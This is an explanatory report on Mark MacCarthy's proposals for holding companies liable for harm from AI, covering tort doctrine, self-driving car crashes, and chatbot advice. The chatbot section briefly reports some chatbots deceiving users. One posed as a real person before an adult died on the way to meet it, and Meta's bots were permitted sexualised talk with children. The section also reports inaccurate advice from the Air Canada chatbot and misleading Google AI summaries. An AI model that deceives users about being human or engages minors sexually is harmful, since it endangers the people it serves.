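# Mark MacCarthy on liability for harm caused by AI systems

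## Who is Mark MacCarthy, and what legal ideas does his argument use?

Mark MacCarthy is a technology policy scholar at Georgetown University and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. He argues that companies should pay for the harm their AI systems do, and that courts can often decide when they should pay by asking whether a human who drove the same way or gave the same advice would be liable. The United States has no national law on liability for AI harm. The Fulcrum's *Who's Responsible When AI Causes Harm?* describes a patchwork of state laws under which victims' protection depends on where they live.

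MacCarthy came to AI liability through government and corporate policy work. Brookings' profile *Mark MacCarthy* lists a doctorate in philosophy from Indiana University and a master's degree in economics from Notre Dame, but no law degree. He worked as an economist at the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration and on the staff of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, where he handled telecommunications, broadcasting and cable. Later, he ran the Washington office of the broadcaster Capital Cities/ABC, was senior vice president for public policy at Visa, and led public policy at the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, until 2019. He has taught at Georgetown since 1999, where his courses cover technology policy and the ethics of AI.

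Although MacCarthy is a philosopher, he wants to keep philosophy out of policy. He told Livi Ray in *GTA Spotlight* (2026), a Georgetown alumni interview, that machine learning is just mathematics and that policymakers should treat AI systems as tools to bring under human control, leaving questions about consciousness for later. His background as a regulator shows in his support for agencies. In *Regulating Digital Industries* (2023), he argued for a single expert agency to oversee digital companies, and in Brookings' *Congress eyes establishing a digital regulator*, he called generalist regulators and courts "ill-equipped" for digital disputes over competition, privacy and content moderation. It is therefore a little surprising that he gives juries such a large role in AI accident cases. He probably does so because jurors already know how to judge what a competent person would have done.

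### His writings on liability

MacCarthy has written four pieces that deal with liability for AI, one of them with a co-author:

- 31 July 2024: in Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* (2024), he reviewed the cars' safety record and promised later posts on a liability system that would compensate victims and encourage safer cars.
- 8 August 2025: in Brookings' *Setting the standard of liability for self-driving cars* (2025), he compared four standards for deciding when a manufacturer should pay for a crash, and recommended using two of them together.
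- 20 August 2025: in *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots* (2025), he carried the comparison with a human over to chatbots.
- 24 June 2026: in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (2026), he and Carl Schonander, a former US diplomat, urged Congress to affirm that AI companies are responsible for the products they release.

He also wrote *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* for Just Security in the summer of 2026, but that article is about safety testing and barely covers who pays for harm.

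These short commentaries for a policy audience don't set out a full legal code. MacCarthy calls his proposals on chatbots "initial thoughts" and concedes that more needs to be said. His Brookings essay on cars is deliberately narrow, and opens by suggesting that policymakers settle one use of AI first, "rather than approach the problem in a comprehensive way". In *Congress Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he had already backed the American practice of regulating the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. He quoted a Stanford panel of AI experts who thought the risks differed too much between fields for general rules to make sense. The drawback is that a rule for cars may not work well for other uses of AI. Judges and juries know what decent driving looks like, but few other uses have such a familiar human benchmark.

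### What a victim must prove in negligence

Tort law lets a person who has been harmed seek compensation by suing whoever is responsible. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges make most of it case by case, though legislatures can change it. It is separate from criminal law, so a defendant who loses a tort case pays damages to the victim and does not go to prison.

Suppose a car's brakes fail and the car hits a cyclist. The cyclist (the plaintiff) sues the manufacturer. Her most basic claim is negligence, which means that the manufacturer is liable because it failed to take reasonable care, and she has to prove four things.

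1. The manufacturer owed her a duty of care.
2. It breached that duty by taking less care than was reasonable.
3. The breach caused the crash.
4. She suffered harm of a kind the law compensates, such as a broken leg or a wrecked bicycle.

The duty of care is easy to establish. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain that everyone owes a general duty of reasonable care to people their activities foreseeably put at risk. The duty does not come from a contract, so it doesn't matter that the cyclist never bought the car.

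Most of the dispute is over breach. The cyclist will want the manufacturer's brake test records, and she will ask whether its engineers followed the usual industry practice. Courts treat a departure from industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. If the manufacturer broke a safety statute meant to prevent this sort of accident, a court may treat the violation as conclusive proof of negligence. But a company can comply with every regulation and still lose, because, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, courts usually regard compliance as necessary but not sufficient.

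The cyclist must also prove causation, meaning that the careless act caused the brake failure and that the brake failure caused her injury. The manufacturer may reply that the driver was speeding and would have hit her even if the brakes had worked. A court will usually reject the claim if nobody could have foreseen the harm. If the engineers did everything reasonable engineers would do, her negligence claim fails even if she can prove everything else, and she bears the loss herself.

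### Three kinds of defect

She can also bring a claim under product liability, which makes manufacturers and sellers liable for harm caused by a defect in a product. The argument is then about what was wrong with the car rather than how the company behaved. There are three kinds of defect.

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, as when one car leaves the factory with a cracked brake hose. A design defect is a fault in the design itself, as when every car of a model has brakes that overheat on a long descent. The third kind of defect is a failure to warn or instruct, as when brakes work well until the fluid is two years old, but the handbook never tells owners to change it. A warning does not always remove liability, however. MacCarthy himself uses the example of failing brakes to argue that a company could not escape liability by telling customers not to rely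 on them.

The law professor John Villasenor applied the same categories to AI in Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms*, using an imaginary system that reads MRI scans. If the system is unreliable on low-resolution images and the maker does not disclose this, a patient with a wrong diagnosis could claim a failure to warn. If the system keeps learning after its sale, and gets better at spotting some abnormalities but much worse at others, the patient could allege a design defect. If the maker promised a feature that feeds radiologists' corrections back into the system, then forgot to include it, there might be a manufacturing defect. That last example is slightly strained because copies of a program are normally identical, so software has few equivalents of the one bad hose. Most arguments about AI will therefore be about design and warnings.

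Many courts use the risk-utility test to decide whether a design is defective. The plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. An alternative is reasonable only if it doesn't spoil the product or add needlessly to its cost.

Suppose the cyclist's expert identifies a larger brake disc that would have stopped the car on that hill. It costs $30 more per car, and the manufacturer sold 200,000 cars, so the change would have cost $6 million. If the larger disc would have prevented 20 crashes with average losses of $500,000, it would have saved $10 million, and a jury could well find the original design defective. If the disc cost $300 more per car, the change would have cost $60 million and her case would look weak. If no brake on the market would have stopped the car, she cannot show a better alternative and loses under this test, even though the brakes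 failed and she did nothing wrong. MacCarthy worries most about this last situation, because self-driving cars are at the limit of what engineers can do and a better alternative may not exist yet.

### What "strict" means

Strict liability is liability without proof of fault. The traditional examples are wild animals and explosives. Someone who stores dynamite in a populated area pays for the damage if it explodes, however careful the storage was. Courts are slow to extend strict liability to new activities. They also tend not to apply it to the manufacturer of a dangerous object after the object has left the manufacturer's control, according to van der Merwe and colleagues.

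American lawyers also call much of product liability "strict," but in a milder sense. According to Villasenor's Brookings paper, a plaintiff with a strict liability claim does not have to prove that anyone was careless or identify where in design or production the flaw arose. She must still prove that the product had an unsafe defect, which for the cyclist means a defect in the brakes.

MacCarthy uses "negligence" and "strict" differently from court papers, which can easily confuse readers of both. He calls the ordinary defect-based approach a negligence standard and uses "strict" only for a rule under which the manufacturer pays whether or not the car was defective.

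| What the cyclist must prove | Usual American name | MacCarthy's name in the car essay |
|---|---|---|
| The maker was careless, and this caused the harm | Negligence | Negligence |
| The product was defective, and the defect caused the harm | Product liability, often "strict" | Product liability under a negligence standard |
| The product caused the harm | Strict liability without a defect, which is rare for products | Strict product liability |

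His label is defensible for design defects, because asking whether the maker passed over a reasonable alternative is nearly the same as asking whether it took reasonable care. Van der Merwe and colleagues likewise say that "strict" is a loose description of product liability, which they see as a mix of stricter and more negligence-like standards that varies from state to state. The label is less accurate for manufacturing defects. If a cracked hose slips past excellent inspectors, the manufacturer is normally liable even though no one was careless, so calling this negligence makes the plaintiff's task sound harder than it is.

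The confusion has practical effects. Middle Tennessee State University's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* warns that current lawsuits seek to make AI developers liable for any conceivable harm tied to their models, citing the "strict products liability" claims in many of them. But those claims normally require a defect, so they are much narrower than the word "strict" suggests. Similarly, when MacCarthy complains that strict liability would burden car makers too heavily, he is objecting to liability without any defect. He wants to keep ordinary product liability.

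All of this assumes that AI counts as a product. In May 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law on whether software does. The most common answer was no, unless the software is part of a physical object. That exception helps the victim of a self-driving car much more than the user of a chatbot. The European Union has gone further through legislation. Axios reported in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that an EU directive would make it easier, from December 2026, to seek compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software.

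### Who pays, and when the law steps in

A carmaker may buy brakes from a supplier and sell the finished car to a taxi firm, and after a crash each of the three can blame the others. AI has a similar chain, in which the developer builds a model or system and the deployer offers it to users or uses it in its own business. One company can be both, as Meta is when it offers its own chatbot, Meta AI. A clinic that offers a therapy service built on another company's model is only a deployer.

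In his two 2025 essays, MacCarthy mostly writes of "manufacturers" and "providers". This works well enough when one company fills both roles, but the distinction is unclear otherwise. He found it unclear, for example, whether an Illinois ban on AI therapy would apply to AI companies directly or only to the firms that use their chatbots to offer therapy. Bills in Congress draw the distinction more clearly. Schonander and MacCarthy support one proposal that would require developers of the most advanced models to plan for catastrophic risks before release, and another that would require deployers to assess their systems' effects on consumers. The proposed AI LEAD Act would create a right to sue in federal court and, according to the National Law Review, would cover deployers who misuse AI tools and allegedly harm someone.

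The other distinction is between ex ante regulation and ex post liability. Ex ante regulation sets rules that a company must meet before any harm occurs. For example, a regulator might refuse to let a car on the market until its brakes pass a stopping test. Ex post liability applies after harm has occurred, such as when a car has injured a cyclist. It can still change what companies do beforehand, because a manufacturer that expects to pay for crashes has a reason to test its brakes even if no regulator requires it. The strength of that reason depends on whether victims can win in court and whether the company can afford to pay for the damage.

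Some regulation, such as a recall, follows the discovery of a defect, often after accidents. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which oversees vehicle safety in the United States, was regulating self-driving cars largely in this way when MacCarthy wrote his first Brookings piece on them in 2024. He thought the system's most glaring flaw was that no level of government required a company to make the case that its cars were reasonably safe.

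## When should the maker of a self-driving car pay for an accident?

MacCarthy's 2025 Brookings commentary concerns cars that drive with nobody at the wheel. Engineers grade automation from Level 0, where a person does everything, to Level 5, where a car can drive safely in all conditions without human help. A Level 2 car, such as a Tesla using Autopilot, can steer, accelerate and brake, but its driver has to keep watching the road and be ready to take over. A Level 4 car, such as a Waymo robotaxi, does all the driving itself, but only in the conditions its maker designed it for. MacCarthy thinks the key liability questions start at Level 4, where there may be no driver to blame for a crash.

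### The verdict against Tesla

Shortly before the commentary appeared, a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million for a crash in which a human driver was also at fault. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it (Insurance Journal, 2026). The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

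The jury found Tesla 33% responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, then added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate for a loss. MacCarthy noted that Tesla's warnings to stay attentive had seemed to protect it from such claims.

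So far the verdict has survived. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn it in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal court of appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), a page that tracks the case, lists the appeal as pending. In July several outside parties filed briefs on Tesla's side:

- In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation argued that the punitive award has no legal basis, because the jury held McGee primarily responsible.
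- The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That would be about $128 million.
- The Chamber and its allies asked the court not to create a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features".

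The Chamber's argument could matter for driverless cars too, because a victim may want to show that the maker should have matched a rival's better system.

Tesla has kept most similar cases away from juries. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a confidential settlement over a 2023 crash in California, in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire truck and killed the driver. According to the report, the Florida case is the only exception to Tesla's pattern of settling just before trial.

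The Florida jury had to divide the blame between McGee and Tesla. The law professor William Widen and the safety engineer Philip Koopman have proposed rules for such cases. Their paper *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* separates the times when a person is supervising the car from the times when it is driving autonomously. Their *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* (2023) adds a short period after a handover during which no court could find the human driver contributorily negligent. The case of a robotaxi with no driver is simpler. MacCarthy would hold the company liable for the robotaxi's poor driving unless a passenger had misused an intervention button like the one in Tesla's robotaxis.

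### Product liability: find the defect

One option is to leave the law alone. John Villasenor argued in a 2014 Brookings paper that product liability had coped with new technology for half a century and would cope with autonomous vehicles. He thought existing precedents already gave manufacturers strong incentives to make safe cars, so manufacturers didn't need broad new statutes to protect them. In one of his examples, a rare software equivalent of the cracked brake hose, a manufacturer accidentally ships a single car with prototype braking software, and a flaw in that software causes a crash.

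MacCarthy objects to relying on product liability alone because the manufacturer holds nearly all the information. Its records of training, testing and upgrades are confidential, and a court can order it to hand over documents only if the victim knows what to ask for. Even then, most people with the expertise to interpret the documents work for the self-driving companies. David Vladeck, a law professor at Georgetown, makes the same point with the example of a pedestrian hit by a car that met the industry's standard for avoiding collisions. She would need an engineer to show that the car could have stopped sooner, and probably an economist to show that the improvement was worth its cost.

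MacCarthy's other objection worries him more. If nobody could yet have made better software, there may be no defect. "Will the legal system really leave them without recourse?" he asks about the victims.

This gap is real but smaller than he suggests, because courts sometimes infer a defect from the way a product failed. Vladeck's example is Toyota, which faced many complaints of sudden acceleration that engineers could not trace to a specific fault. An Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million anyway, and Toyota moved to settle hundreds of other injury claims. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) reports that a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang that exploded. Still, victims can't count on this inference. Kevin Webb notes in the *Richmond Journal of Law & Technology* that some states do not recognise it and others apply it reluctantly.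 Some courts expect the vehicle to be fairly new and the part never to have been repaired.

### Strict liability: pay without a defect

Vladeck would keep product liability for crashes traced to a defect and add strict liability for crashes that no one can explain. He argues that innocent people should not bear these losses, and that manufacturers can absorb them or spread them through the price of their cars. He would also rather spend money on victims than on lawyers and experts, and he thinks a predictable rule would be better for innovation than long arguments about fault.

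MacCarthy finds strict liability for inexplicable crashes attractive but unworkable as an addition to product liability. The parties would have to litigate every case to find out whether the crash was inexplicable, and the rule was partly meant to avoid litigation. He concludes that strict liability "can only function as a replacement" for the fault-based system, but he thinks it would be too harsh in that role. A manufacturer would pay even when a competent, attentive human driver would have had the same crash, and would face "prohibitively high liability costs".

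Vladeck has a good answer on litigation. Under his scheme, the manufacturer pays whether the car was defective or failed for reasons nobody can discover, so the victim doesn't need to know which happened. She can plead both, as plaintiffs in product cases often do, and the court can treat the accident itself as proof of a defect. The distinction would still matter if she wanted punitive damages or if the manufacturer wanted to recover its money from a sensor supplier, but most victims could ignore it. MacCarthy pictures a no-fault system in which victims claim compensation without suing, but Vladeck expressly rejected that and wanted the courts to run his scheme.

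The charge of harshness also applies only partly to Vladeck. His rule is for cars that fail. In his example, a car programmed to steer into a wall rather than hit a pedestrian instead brakes gently and hits her. It is not obvious that he would make the manufacturer pay if a car did everything right and still could not stop. The objection is much stronger against the broader rule that MacCarthy himself defines, under which the manufacturer pays for any damage its car causes. Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* sets out a plan closer to that rule, in which charges on manufacturers would finance a national fund to compensate people for bodily injuries.

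MacCarthy gives no estimate to support the concern that strict liability would be prohibitively expensive. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith has roughly calculated liability exposure, but he warns that his numbers are imprecise and his assumptions arbitrary. The relevant figure is how much more strict liability would cost than the human driver standard that MacCarthy prefers. To use invented numbers, if a robotaxi crashes once every 500,000 miles and the average crash costs $50,000, strict liability would cost its maker 10 cents a mile. If a competent human would have avoided four-fifths of those crashes, the maker would owe 8 cents a mile under the human driver standard anyway, so strict liability would add only 2 cents. The real share could be very different, but without an estimate of it there is little basis for calling the extra cost prohibitive. Vladeck replies that manufacturers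 could build the cost into the price, and that it should be low if the cars are as safe as their makers expect.

MacCarthy's position on strict liability is unclear. His introduction calls it "workable if combined with the reasonable human driver standard", but the body of the commentary treats it only as a replacement for fault-based product liability. These statements are compatible if he means that strict liability can't be added to fault-based product liability but can work with a defence based on human driving. The manufacturer would then pay for every crash unless it proved that a competent human driver would have crashed too. MacCarthy hints at this rule when he complains that strict liability gives manufacturers no chance to prove this. The rule would be good for victims, since the burden of proof would fall on the company, which has the data. But he never states it explicitly, and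 his final recommendation omits strict liability.

### Shavell's version: pay the state

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, also favours strict liability but would send the damages to the state. His reason, given in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), is that ordinary strict liability does nothing to reduce accidents.

MacCarthy imagines a collision between two driverless cars in which each owner loses $25,000, for a total cost to society of $50,000. If each manufacturer compensates the other car's owner, it recovers the $25,000 from its own customers through a charge per mile. Each owner still bears $25,000 per crash, the same as if nobody were liable.

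Suppose that a $1,000 safety improvement to car A would prevent an average of 0.025 crashes. It would save society 0.025 × $50,000 = $1,250, so it is worth buying. But A's owner would save only 0.025 × $25,000 = $625, and so wouldn't buy it. If the damages went to the state, each crash would cost A's owner $25,000 in personal losses plus a $25,000 charge for the harm to B. The improvement would then save the owner the full $1,250.

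MacCarthy objects that this leaves victims without compensation. Shavell deliberately leaves compensation out of his measure of social welfare and deals with it under insurance, so his best reply is that liability should reduce accidents and insurance should compensate the injured. MacCarthy sees lawsuits over individual crashes mainly as a way to compensate people, so the two disagree about what liability is for. Shavell's model also covers only accidents between two driverless cars. A pedestrian buys no car and pays no charge per mile, so the payments would not cancel out, and ordinary strict liability would give manufacturers a reason to protect her.

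Shavell does support MacCarthy's point about information. He doubts that courts could set sensible standards on matters such as whether a car's sensors should detect black ice. Under strict liability, courts would not have to, because a manufacturer that pays for every crash has its own reason to look for any safety measure worth its cost.

### The reasonable human driver

Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Winning the Imitation Game*, suggest judging the car's driving instead of its design. They want legislatures to create the category of computer driver, so that a victim could bring an ordinary negligence claim over the way the car drove. The manufacturer would pay if a competent, attentive and unimpaired person would have avoided the accident. The usual rules on shared blame would still apply, so a pedestrian who ran into the road might recover less. States would continue to regulate drivers,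 and the federal government equipment.

MacCarthy prefers this standard. Judges and juries already use it in ordinary crash cases, and the victim does not have to find the fault in the software or show that anyone could have fixed it. The standard covers the mistakes self-driving cars are notorious for, such as driving on the wrong side of the road. It also gives the manufacturer a fair defence when a good driver would have crashed too. Because a statute would name the manufacturer as the one who pays, courts could avoid the question of whether software can be a legal person. In August 2025 he was still describing this as something a new law could do.

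Under this standard, a victim would still need video and sensor records to show what the car did, and the company would probably hold them. But asking for a recording of one crash is far easier than asking for the right document from years of software development.

Its main weakness is that it is too lenient. Vladeck illustrates this with a 1957 Louisiana case in which a car hit a Mrs. Arnold after she hurried into a New Orleans street. The court excused the driver because a human being needs a moment to react and "is not a mechanical robot", an excuse that doesn't apply to a driverless car. Vladeck expected courts to ask whether the driverless car had performed as well as most others and met its manufacturer's specification.

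### The reasonable computer driver

Under Webb's "reasonable car standard", a court would compare the car's behaviour with data from other automated cars in similar situations, and the manufacturer would be liable only if its car had done worse than a reasonable one. MacCarthy treats the standard as an alternative to product liability, but Webb made it a threshold within strict product liability that would keep weak claims out of court.

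MacCarthy rejects a separate standard that would judge a self-driving car against other self-driving cars. He sees the appeal of expecting more from a computer than from a person, and asks why one brand should be excused because no human could have reacted in time if another brand's car would have stopped. But under this standard, a company could escape liability for an absurd mistake by showing that every rival's car would have made it too. It is also unclear whether the benchmark would be the average car, an industry code or the best that current technology allows, and the last of these would bring back the arguments about feasibility that make design cases so hard. He would instead have victims with this kind of complaint sue under product liability, where he thinks their cases would be no harder to win.

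Webb would disagree about the difficulty. He argues that comparing how two cars behaved would be much cheaper and less intrusive than comparing lines of code. He admits that early comparisons would rest on few cars and that manufacturers might resist handing over their data, though he expects courts to compel them. His argument is strongest when several companies run large fleets on the same streets, but it does little for the victim of an unusual crash that no rival's car has faced.

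### Three accidents

MacCarthy recommends the human driver standard together with existing product liability. Koopman had already taken a similar view in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023). He kept product liability for its usual role but did not want it to be the only recourse for everyday crashes.

Three imaginary accidents show how the rules differ. In the first, a driverless car drives into wet cement and injures a worker. Any attentive human driver would have avoided the accident, but no rival system would have. In the second, the car hits a pedestrian who appeared too suddenly for any human driver to stop, though a rival's car would have stopped. In the third, neither a human nor any existing car could have avoided the collision. In all three, the victim did nothing wrong and every part of the car worked as its makers intended. MacCarthy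 mentions wet cement and a faster rival but does not apply every rule to such cases, so the results below are this report's, not his.

| Does the manufacturer pay? | Wet cement | Sudden pedestrian | Unavoidable collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product liability | Probably not, as no rival has a better design | Possibly, as the rival's system suggests a better design | No |
| Strict liability, as MacCarthy defines it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
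| Reasonable human driver | Yes | No | No |
| Reasonable computer driver | No, unless an industry code demands more | Yes, if the rival's car is typical | No |
| MacCarthy's combination | Yes, under the human driver standard | Possibly, under product liability | No |

Under Shavell's version of strict liability the manufacturer would also pay every time, but the victims would get nothing from it.

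The combination helps most in the wet cement case, where the worker might well lose under product liability alone. The pedestrian's claim is much less secure, because she has to prove that the rival's system was a reasonable alternative at a reasonable cost. MacCarthy concedes that such cases are hard to win, and they could become even harder in Florida if the Eleventh Circuit accepts the Chamber's argument about non-standard features. He would rather have regulators require faster-than-human reactions.

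Walker Smith's test looks better for the pedestrian than MacCarthy's, provided that she can get the rival's data. Walker Smith considers a car's performance unreasonable if either a human driver or a comparable automated system could have done better, so she could win by showing that the rival's car would have stopped. She would not need a separate argument about design and cost, and MacCarthy himself has doubts about design cases. MacCarthy says that he and Walker Smith reached roughly the same conclusion, which is true for the cement and the unavoidable collision but not for the pedestrian.

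The victim of the unavoidable collision gets no compensation under MacCarthy's approach, Walker Smith's or any of the fault-based rules. The law usually treats someone hit by a careful human driver the same way. MacCarthy's answer to his question about recourse is therefore sometimes that the legal system will leave an innocent person to bear the loss.

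## Who should answer for what a chatbot says?

Twelve days after his commentary on cars, MacCarthy applied the same idea to chatbots. Reuters had just reported that an internal Meta policy document allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta then apparently withdrew that language. Another Reuters story described an adult who died on the way to a date in New York with a chatbot that had posed as a real person. The Texas attorney general opened an investigation of Meta and Character.AI, which offers role-playing chatbots, and Senator Josh Hawley announced his own investigation of Meta. MacCarthy thought that consumer protection and product liability law could both help, but that policymakers lacked a principle to explain what these laws have in common.

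### The human-comparison test

MacCarthy argues that a company should be liable when its chatbot gives advice, guidance or recommendations "that would create liability if provided by a human". He adapted this principle from the reasonable human driver standard, replacing bad driving with bad advice. The company can be responsible because its employees decide what the chatbot may say. The chatbot has no consciousness or independent agency, so it can't be responsible for anything.

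Comparing an AI system to a human is harder for advice than for driving. Every driver owes roughly the same care to everyone else on the road, but an adviser might be a doctor, a friend, the author of a book or a stranger in a bar, and their legal duties differ widely. The test therefore gives a clear answer only after a court has decided which kind of adviser to compare the chatbot to, and much of the argument over chatbot liability is about that choice.

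MacCarthy finds support in a Canadian small-claims case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days. A linked page on the same website gave the opposite rule, and the airline refused the refund. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including chatbots, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages.

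MacCarthy reads the case as treating a chatbot like an agent of the company. The tribunal reasoned more simply that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website" and that a static page would have made no difference. It didn't ask what a human agent would have owed Moffatt. The decision is good authority for holding the company responsible, at least in British Columbia, but it lends little support to comparing a chatbot with a human agent.

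The same is true of a much bigger case, in which a Munich court held Google liable in June 2026 for the AI summaries that appear above its search results. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, report that the court saw the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities". They also make MacCarthy's comparison, arguing that Google would be liable if it had hired people to write the summaries. But on their account, the court did not need that comparison, because it held Google responsible for the summaries as Google's own words.

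### Doctors, lawyers and chatbots without a licence

MacCarthy holds that a doctor, therapist or lawyer who uses a chatbot at work stays liable for any errors, just as they would without AI. But when a chatbot answers legal, medical or mental health questions directly from members of the public, he considers the company behind it to be practising the profession without a licence. He also suggests that the company should be liable if the advice would be malpractice coming from a human professional.

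Suppose a woman has chest pain after a long flight. Her doctor consults a chatbot, which suggests a pulled muscle, and the doctor sends her home with a blood clot in her lung. Under MacCarthy's rule, the doctor is liable for the mistake. If she asks the chatbot herself and gets the same reply, the company that makes the chatbot is liable. Real claims like this exist. In an article published by Middle Tennessee State University in August 2026, Tyler Tone of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, writes that one tracker lists nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. One plaintiff is a Florida pastor who blames ChatGPT's medical advice for a pulmonary embolism.

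The malpractice half of the rule is attractive. Experts would tell the jury what a competent doctor would have said to the woman, as they do in malpractice trials now, and nobody would need to explain how the model works.

The licensing half is much harsher than MacCarthy seems to notice. Someone who treats patients without a licence breaks the law even if the treatment is excellent. By the same logic, a company would be in the wrong every time its chatbot gave medical advice, even when it correctly told the woman to go to hospital at once. MacCarthy says companies must either make sure the answers are not dangerous or stop their chatbots from responding to such questions. But a safe answer doesn't supply the missing licence, so on a strict reading companies would have to stop their chatbots from responding. That would be a loss for anyone who asks a chatbot because no doctor is available.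 It would also do little for victims, who would still have to show that the advice was bad and that it harmed them.

Even the malpractice comparison may get weaker as doctors use more AI. In his 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan imagines that nearly all competent doctors diagnose a certain illness with the same model. When the model makes a mistake, its developer can say that the model did no worse than the profession, because the profession was using it. Ramakrishnan is criticising tests based on error rates, whereas MacCarthy would judge one particular answer. But a jury would face much the same problem if it heard that any competent doctor would have accepted the model's diagnosis.

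### Can a company protect itself with a warning?

MacCarthy argues that AI companies cannot excuse harm by saying they told users not to rely on their chatbots, just as the carmaker in his example could not excuse failing brakes by telling drivers not to rely on them. He says the law requires manufacturers to make products reasonably safe for foreseeable uses, and people will obviously ask medical and legal questions of a chatbot that can discuss anything in ordinary language.

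The analogy is imperfect because a driver can't get a second opinion on the brakes before each stop, while a person who asks a chatbot about two medicines can often check the answer with a pharmacist. Tone would go further and treat general information from chatbots as "buyer beware", since the public knows that chatbots make things up. In the Canadian case, however, the Civil Resolution Tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another, and the Munich court rejected Google's argument that users could verify the summaries themselves.

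MacCarthy adds that AI companies are apparently giving up medical disclaimers anyway, and quotes a finding that fewer than 1% of model outputs answering medical questions in 2025 included a warning. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou report this figure in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025). Between February and April 2025, they asked each model 500 medical questions three times and checked the answers for disclaimers.

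| Year of the models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The 2022 figure is for one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 2025 figure is an average of four models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them in 1.8% of answers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave them in 2.1%.

The study's definition of a disclaimer matters more than the number of models. Sharma and colleagues counted only statements that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice, so an answer that merely suggested seeing a doctor did not count. They also reached the models through programming interfaces, so they would have missed any notice on a chatbot's own web page. The study is good evidence that models have stopped saying "I am not a doctor", but not that they have stopped telling people to see one, as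 a reader might infer from the word "warning" in MacCarthy's quotation. For the woman with chest pain, advice to see a doctor today would be far more useful than a reminder that she was talking to software, and it could well decide her lawsuit.

MacCarthy's argument survives this, because he thinks a disclaimer would not be a complete defence even if every answer had one.

### Doctor, author or stranger?

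MacCarthy deals with free speech briefly, saying that a chatbot would have a free speech defence if a human speaker would. This is a bigger concession than it seems, because American law protects many people who give dangerously bad information.

Tone's main example is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*. Two mushroom hunters relied on an encyclopedia that wrongly identified a mushroom as safe, and both needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher and lost. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. Other courts have rejected claims over a nursing textbook and a metalsmithing manual. A stranger may owe even less than a publisher. In a 1959 Pennsylvania case, a man taunted a visitor into jumping into a trench full of water, and the visitor drowned. The court found no liability for the taunting. Tone argues that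 AI output should largely be free from liability if the law would protect the same words in a book or from a stranger.

This test also compares the chatbot to a human. Tone and MacCarthy disagree mainly about which kind of human. The company owes the user a great deal of care if the chatbot is like a doctor, but almost none if it is like an author. MacCarthy doesn't explain how a court should choose between the two comparisons.

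One sensible way to choose is to ask whether the chatbot applied its information to the user's own situation. A chatbot that explains blood clots in general is like a medical encyclopedia, but one that asks a woman about her symptoms and her flight, then tells her she doesn't need a hospital, is doing what a doctor does. Tone accepts that courts are most likely to find a duty of care when a professional or other trusted speaker has a special relationship with the listener, and that a chatbot's guidance goes well beyond static information. *Winter* is also an imperfect match, because the publisher had printed someone else's work, whereas a chatbot's company has no outside author to blame.

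Tone's best argument is that a company that fears lawsuits may block whole subjects, because it can't review every chatbot answer the way a publisher can read a book before printing it. Schneier and Sanders expect a similar loss, since liability could make AI doctors and lawyers unprofitable, but they are "OK with this outcome".

American companies may also rely on Section 230, a 1996 law under which an internet service doesn't count as the publisher of information from "another information content provider". It protects Meta when a user posts a lie on Facebook. MacCarthy doesn't discuss it. Schneier and Sanders think it fits AI summaries poorly, because the software rewrites its sources much as a journalist would. On that view, the company is the source of the words and can't defend itself by saying they came from someone else.

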